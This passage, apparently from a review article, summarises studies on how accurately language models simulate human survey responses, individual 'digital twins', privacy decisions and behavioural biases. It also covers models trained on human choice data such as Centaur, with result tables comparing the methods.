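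Large assistants did better than base models in this test, the opposite of what Binz and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the assistants to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other. An assistant may estimate well how opinion divides even if its own choices don't reflect that division. For a survey, asking a model once how a group would split may therefore be cheaper and more accurate than running a thousand personas and counting their answers.

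Newer models do well at this level. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 put roughly 6% of opinion survey respondents under the wrong answer (an average distance of about 0.06 from the real answers). They got the direction of differences between groups right in 82.9% and 80.9% of cases, a modest improvement on the 76.8% achieved by a conventional statistical model based on demographics.

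### Digital twins

A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the largest test so far. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

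Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The results for different amounts of information were:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model answering | 0.734 | 0.080 |
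| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Information about the person raised the model's accuracy only from 73% to 75%. Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts did not improve accuracy significantly.

The twins did improve the correlation, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen even when the errors are no smaller. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while the twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but only the twins rank the two people correctly. A correlation of 0.20 is still too weak for an assistant that has to decide on someone's behalf.

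The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model without a persona than to those of the people they were based on. The twins' group averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from surveying only ten people. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

### Interviews and past decisions

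Interviews have produced better results for opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and they repeated these two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant. It had to pick the person's exact answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

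| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because people don't always give the same answers when asked again. Researchers often divide scores by this ceiling, which would raise 72.8% to 92%. The same division would give 75% to a method that uses no information about individuals and always picks the most common answer.

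By that standard, demographics and self-written paragraphs barely helped, while interviews and surveys helped considerably. They also raised the spread of the simulated answers from 70% to 87% of the human spread. A random fifth of each two-hour interview still gave 67.1%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full two hours.

These gains are larger than those of the digital twins, perhaps because the questions were closer to what people had talked about. The interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten, and information from which the model could infer the answer to another four in ten. The twins were tested on new studies covering a wide range of unfamiliar topics.

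When money was at stake, interviews and surveys did not predict people's choices better than demographics did. Across five economic games, the average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The correlation with people's choices was also lower with interviews and surveys than with demographics. Park and colleagues link this to models choosing more rationally than people do. They also suggest that interviews show what people value but not how they act on it when incentives are involved.

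Past decisions may be a better guide to new ones. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) turned people's earlier answers about privacy into short written personas. Their system, Narriva, writes several candidate personas, uses each to predict the answers it was based on, keeps the best one and revises it based on its mistakes. The researchers then tested the persona on questions the system had not seen.

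In one of the five datasets, Britons said whether a smart-home assistant could share particular data with particular recipients. A model given a persona written from someone's earlier sharing decisions predicted 87% of new ones, compared with 67% when the persona was written from general attitudes to privacy. A persona about a twentieth as long as the full list of answers worked as well as the list itself. Across the five datasets, a model given personas was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than one with no information about the person.

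The 87% was measured under unusually favourable conditions. The old and new questions had the same format, and all the decisions were hypothetical. For some questions, a simpler baseline would also have done well. When asked about sharing thermostat history with an entertainment app, the personas correctly predicted the answers of 50 of 54 people, but answering "unacceptable" for everyone would have been right for 47. People were more divided about sharing sleeping hours with a fitness app, and the personas correctly predicted 41 of 58 answers.

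Records of decisions also go out of date. Fawaz and colleagues used personas from a 2014 American survey to predict the distribution of answers in a 2023 survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, personas based on decisions scored 0.68 when drawn from the 2014 survey and 0.78 when drawn from the 2023 survey. Personas based on attitudes did not show this decline, scoring 0.81 with the old survey and 0.74 with the new one. The technology people make decisions about has changed faster than their general attitudes to privacy.

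### Biases that models reduce, amplify or reverse

A simulation of shoppers or investors has to reproduce the predictable errors people make. In *How human is the machine?*, Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025) tested well-known consumer biases in ten experiments with 66,000 model conversations. Some biases were weaker in the models than in people, some were stronger, and some ran in the opposite direction. Answers to the same prompt also differed between models, and when the same model was asked again later. No single correction can fix all of this, because making a model less rational across the board would bring the weaker biases closer to human levels but move the stronger ones further away.

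The human errors that models fail to reproduce are often mistakes in reasoning. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), digital twins based on GPT-4.1 mini tracked people's responses to product prices well, with a correlation of 0.86. They tracked people less closely on two biases where people rely on intuition but the model reasoned correctly. The correlation was 0.34 to 0.50 for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

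Reproducing a famous bias is weak evidence that a model behaves like people. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published scenario but none in a new one. They had probably learned the classic result from descriptions of the experiment in the training data, so simulations need testing on unpublished scenarios.

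Role prompts can make a model less rational, but it is difficult to match human levels of irrationality. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that models gave less rational answers when told to respond as real-world retail investors. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models given fairly neutral prompts reproduced people's preference for the current state of affairs and their sensitivity to how a choice is worded. When told to simulate bias, the models exaggerated it and showed effects that people did not. The survey *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also notes that models are more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented.

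### Training on human choices

Developers can also train a model on people's choices instead of giving it a description of a person. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101. This dataset, the predecessor of Psych-201, contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data, and it predicted people's responses better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The best result from adding personal details was 0.02. Post-training can evidently make a model more human-like when the goal is to predict people rather than help them.

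It is less certain how far this carries over to new tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. All fourteen beat the study's best model without this training, which had 14 billion parameters, when tested on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 new experiments.

Critics had also suspected that such models only continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using the task itself. Oh and Gobet tested this by hiding what the options and outcomes were while leaving the earlier choices visible. The models lost about 76% of their gain from training, so they seem to use the task's content.

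A model that predicts people's behaviour well in general does not necessarily predict a particular person's behaviour well. When Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. Part of the problem is that Psych-101 does not link the same person's data across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) therefore had 601 people each do several of twelve tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

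For tasks about risk and delay, the negative log-likelihood was 0.889 when the model saw only the new task, 0.858 when it also saw somebody else's choices in another task, and 0.790 when it saw the person's own. The person's own history therefore raised the probability that the model typically gave to their actual choices from about 41% to 45%. The improvement is small, but most of it depends on having the right person's history. Without such training, the extra history did not reliably help, and in social tasks it made an ordinary Qwen model's predictions worse. Asano and colleagues found smaller gains for tasks left out of the training, and in one of these tasks the model's predictions varied less than people's choices did.

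Park and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training a model and describing a person to it. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, for the same survey questions:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers in the prompt, no training | 69.0% |
| Training on other people's answers, with demographics only | 62.2% |
| Training on other people's answers, with interviews and surveys | 75.2% |

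Training worked best, but only when combined with detailed information about the person. It also requires other people's answers to the questions being studied. Where those answers exist, a conventional statistical method did nearly as well as the trained language model, scoring 72.6%. In the economic games, training reduced the error to 0.24, mostly by making the model give the same answer for almost everyone, like model A in the invented example.

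The most useful information for predicting a person's decision is what they decided in similar situations before. Interviews and attitude surveys mainly help predict other attitudes, and demographic facts add little to predictions about an individual. Training a model on human choices works better than giving it a description of the person when the training data cover similar tasks. Neither method has been shown to predict individuals well in a new kind of choice with real money at stake.
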